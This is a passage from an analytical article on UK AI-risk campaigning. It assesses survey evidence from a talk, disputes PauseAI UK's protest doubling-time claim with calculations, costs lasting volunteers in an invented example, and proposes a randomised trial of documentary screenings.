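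About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people's answers across both. Among those 89, 33% raised their estimate. If none of the other attendees changed their minds, the share falls to 16%. The true figure is probably between the two, unless people who disliked the talk were especially likely to skip the second survey and had lowered their estimates.

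The talk had the most effect on newcomers, but only 16 of the 89 said they had previously heard little or nothing about the subject. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A campaigner might reasonably guess that the same talk would do more good in front of a less informed audience, but there are two reservations. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who had just heard a surprising argument might be more inclined to say they had known little. Also, newcomers who chose to attend a talk about human extinction may be more open to the idea than newcomers at a Rotary lunch.

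Soares was assessing his own talk, but the paper discusses self-selection and the social pressure to report a higher estimate. The lack of a later survey is much harder to fix. The statistical tests make it very unlikely that random changes produced the shift, but they can't show whether the audience would have given the same answers in June.

The average increase was close to the 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, although one audience had spent an hour on the subject and the other had seen a single news item. This may be a coincidence, or asking people the same question twice with a warning in between may itself produce an increase of a few points.

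### Who is still there six months later

Humans in Control sets itself a harder test than any of these surveys. It thinks the teams it has formed and the presentations it has run show only that people are willing to take part. It cares more about whether volunteers stay, take meaningful responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. It considered it too early to judge any of these.

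AI Reality Check took place on 14 November 2026, so the six-month mark falls in mid-May 2027. Until then, the group can report at most how many talks its volunteers gave, how many people came and how many signed up. The May figure won't mean much unless the group kept a list of who was already volunteering before that day. Without one, it could easily count people who gave the talks as people the talks recruited.

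*From Catastrophic to Concrete* stated in November 2025 that communication centred on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". The paper was arguing for a different message, about jobs and children, and it appeared before the London marches of 2026. Whether its conclusion still holds depends on what counts as sustained mobilisation. PauseAI UK has about a hundred reliable participants, which is sustained participation by most standards but a small mobilisation for a country of nearly 70 million.

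### Whether protests double every seven months

In spring 2026, PauseAI UK told donors that attendance at its protests had grown very roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months. If that growth continued, even a tiny movement would soon become large.

The reader who had asked how many MPs came to the screening in Parliament, very probably Michaël Trazzi, questioned this claim too. He pointed out that half of the 300 people at the February 2026 march had come with Pull the Plug, as PauseAI UK had said. He estimated that about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people had come to four protests specifically to support a pause, and doubted that this number was doubling every seven months.

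The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of final to initial turnout, and the doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings. November 2023 to February 2026 is 27 months. Over that period, growth from 20 to 300 is 3.9 doublings, or one every 6.9 months, and growth from 20 to 150 is 2.9 doublings, or one every 9.3 months.

| Starting point | Doubling time if 300 marched in February 2026 | If 150 did |
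|---|---|---|
| November 2023, about 20 people | 6.9 months | 9.3 months |
| May 2024, about 20 people | 5.4 months | 7.2 months |
| June 2025, about 75 people | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |

(Calculated from the critic's approximate turnouts. He gives 75 for June 2025 separately from his list of four.)

PauseAI UK's doubling time is therefore about right if every marcher counts and the series starts in November 2023. The critic's correction, which counts half the marchers, lengthens it by more than two months. Starting in May 2024 brings the corrected figure back to about seven months, because turnout was the same at both protests and the later start leaves out six months without growth. Counting half the marchers removes one doubling whatever the start date. That makes a modest difference over two years, but it doubles the estimate over the last eight months, when turnout doubled only twice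 on the full count.

The table omits the February 2025 protest, whose turnout both sides consider unusually low. Using that protest as the starting point would make growth look even faster.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, largely accepted the criticism. He told the reader that he had not meant seven months to be taken seriously as a specific number, and that his main point was that protests were growing at an increasing rate. He agreed that 300 might overstate the trend, but thought 150 was slightly too low, because many people had come for both groups and more had signed up through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug. He also called the 300 figure highly uncertain. Organisers usually count the most people present at one time, and this crowd was too big for anyone to see all at once.

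Sign-ups give some support to Miller, since they exclude anyone who registered with Pull the Plug. The critic reports just over 100 for June 2025 and 227 for February 2026, so sign-ups doubled in roughly seven months. About three quarters of those who signed up in June came. If the same share came in February, PauseAI brought around 170 people, a little above the critic's figure. However, two data points can't establish a trend, and the first is approximate.

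The disagreement grows when the estimates are projected forward. A crowd of 300 that doubles every seven months would reach about 10,600 by February 2029, while a crowd of 150 that doubles every 9.3 months would reach about 2,200. If nothing slowed the growth, the crowds would reach a million in late 2032 and late 2035 respectively. This is why PauseAI UK's most hopeful scenario also needs a catastrophe that frightens the whole country.

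An accurate count of November's march to Downing Street could have helped show whether turnout was following the faster or the slower trend. The faster trend predicts about 700 people on that date and the slower one about 290. The reported turnout of "hundreds" is consistent with either figure, and the Russian state agency's estimate of 1,000 is higher than both. Next time, PauseAI UK could have two volunteers count independently as marchers pass a narrow point, and ask every tenth person which group they came with.

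Even a perfect count would not show how much of the growth PauseAI UK caused. Miller compares London with other cities and notes that it has consistently had the largest AI protests since 2023, but he adds that there are "a million confounders". London also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers, some of whom would presumably need little persuading to protest. His better point is that some form of PauseAI will exist with or without donors' money, so they should ask how much bigger the protests would be with it.

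### What a lasting volunteer costs: an invented example

The following example uses invented figures to show how much a group's result can change as it corrects its own count. A group spends £1,000 on a screening, including the licence, the room, publicity and some staff time. Eighty people come, at a cost of £12.50 per person. Six months later, the group surveys them to find out who still volunteers at least three hours a month.

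1. Forty people reply, and six of them are active. If the other forty are the same, the screening produced twelve lasting volunteers, at about £83 each.
2. The group suspects that active people are more likely to answer its emails. It phones twenty of those who didn't reply, chosen at random, and finds one active volunteer. That suggests two among all forty, so the total is eight, at £125 each.
3. Some of the eight would have joined anyway. More people had wanted to come than the room could hold, so the group had drawn lots for the seats, and eighty people had missed out. Four of those eighty are now active volunteers despite never having seen the film. The screening therefore added four, at £250 each.

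The final cost per volunteer is three times the first estimate, although the group reported its figures honestly and calculated correctly. The numbers are also so small that chance could strongly affect the result. With eight volunteers out of eighty in one group and four out of eighty in the other, the true effect could plausibly be anything from no extra volunteers to about ten. The £1,000 could therefore have recruited nobody, or recruited extra volunteers at around £100 each.

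The sum also leaves out the unpaid hours spent running the screening. If five volunteers each spent ten hours on it, the group should ask what else they could have done with those fifty hours. Phoning people who had already signed up might have kept more of them involved.

PauseAI UK's real figures give a rough sense of scale. It spends about £100,000 a year and has about 100 people who reliably turn up, or £1,000 a year per person. This is not comparable with the £250, because the money also pays for lobbying and conferences, and Miller's hundred people did not all join in one year. But a local screening that added lasting volunteers at £250 each would be cheap by that standard.

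### Letting chance decide who goes first

Few hosts will have an overflow crowd and draw lots for seats. A federation or a funder with many hosts could get a better comparison by choosing at random which of them receive a screening first. If the group can't serve everyone at once, some have to wait anyway, and a coin toss is at least as fair as any other way of choosing. Nobody loses the film permanently. A trial with congregations might work like this:

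1. The group recruits forty congregations that want to show *The AI Doc* and will accept either an October or a May date.
2. It pairs congregations of similar size, region and politics, and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair goes first.
3. Before October, it records who in every congregation already volunteers, and publishes what it will count as success.
4. Twenty congregations hold their screenings in October, with the same discussion and the same request for action.
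5. In April the group compares all forty. It counts active volunteers and letters to legislators across each whole congregation, including people who stayed at home.
6. The other twenty hold their screenings in May.

The coin toss in the fifth step deals with the selection effect because it makes the twenty early congregations similar on average to the twenty late ones. Alarming news about AI during the winter would reach both groups.

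Forty congregations would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If each has 150 members, and one member in 200 would start volunteering without any screening, each side of 20 congregations would have 15 new volunteers. If 40 people attend each October screening and the rate in the invented example holds, the screenings would add two lasting volunteers per congregation. The early side would then have 55, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the screenings add only one volunteer for every two congregations, the early side would have 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about 15% of the time, and more often if volunteers tend to join in groups of friends.

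Opinions would be harder to measure than volunteering. If 40 of 150 members came and their estimates of the risk rose by six points, as they did at Harvard, the average across the congregation would rise by only 1.6 points. Detecting that would probably take several thousand survey answers in each group. Volunteers and letters are therefore better to count, and they are also higher on the ladder.

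The trial would be difficult to run. At £1,000 a screening, it would cost £40,000, two fifths of PauseAI UK's annual budget, before the cost of a survey. Some congregations on the waiting list would lose interest, and members of others could watch the film at home, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Pastors may reasonably refuse to tell a campaign about their members' political activity. They could report totals without names, but the campaign would have to trust their counts.

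Many campaigners also believe that very little time is left, and may not want to delay a screening by seven months just to learn something. This objection is serious if a group could show the film everywhere in October, but much weaker if it has enough staff for only twenty screenings that autumn.

The group would also learn little from the trial about the top rung of the ladder. A national law applies to all forty congregations, so there would be no difference between them to measure. The group could look for a change in what local legislators say, but several congregations might share one legislator, and forty congregations would be far too few to detect an effect.

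A single local group could run a smaller version with almost no money by randomising what it does after an event. It could take everyone who left their details, phone half of them within two days, email the rest as usual, and count how many in each half are active six months later. It could also alternate between screenings, asking for letters that night at one and inviting people to a meeting that week at the next. PauseAI and the makers of *The AI Doc* have different instincts about which works better. Either test would need several hundred sign-ups to give a meaningful result, so most chapters would have to pool their data.
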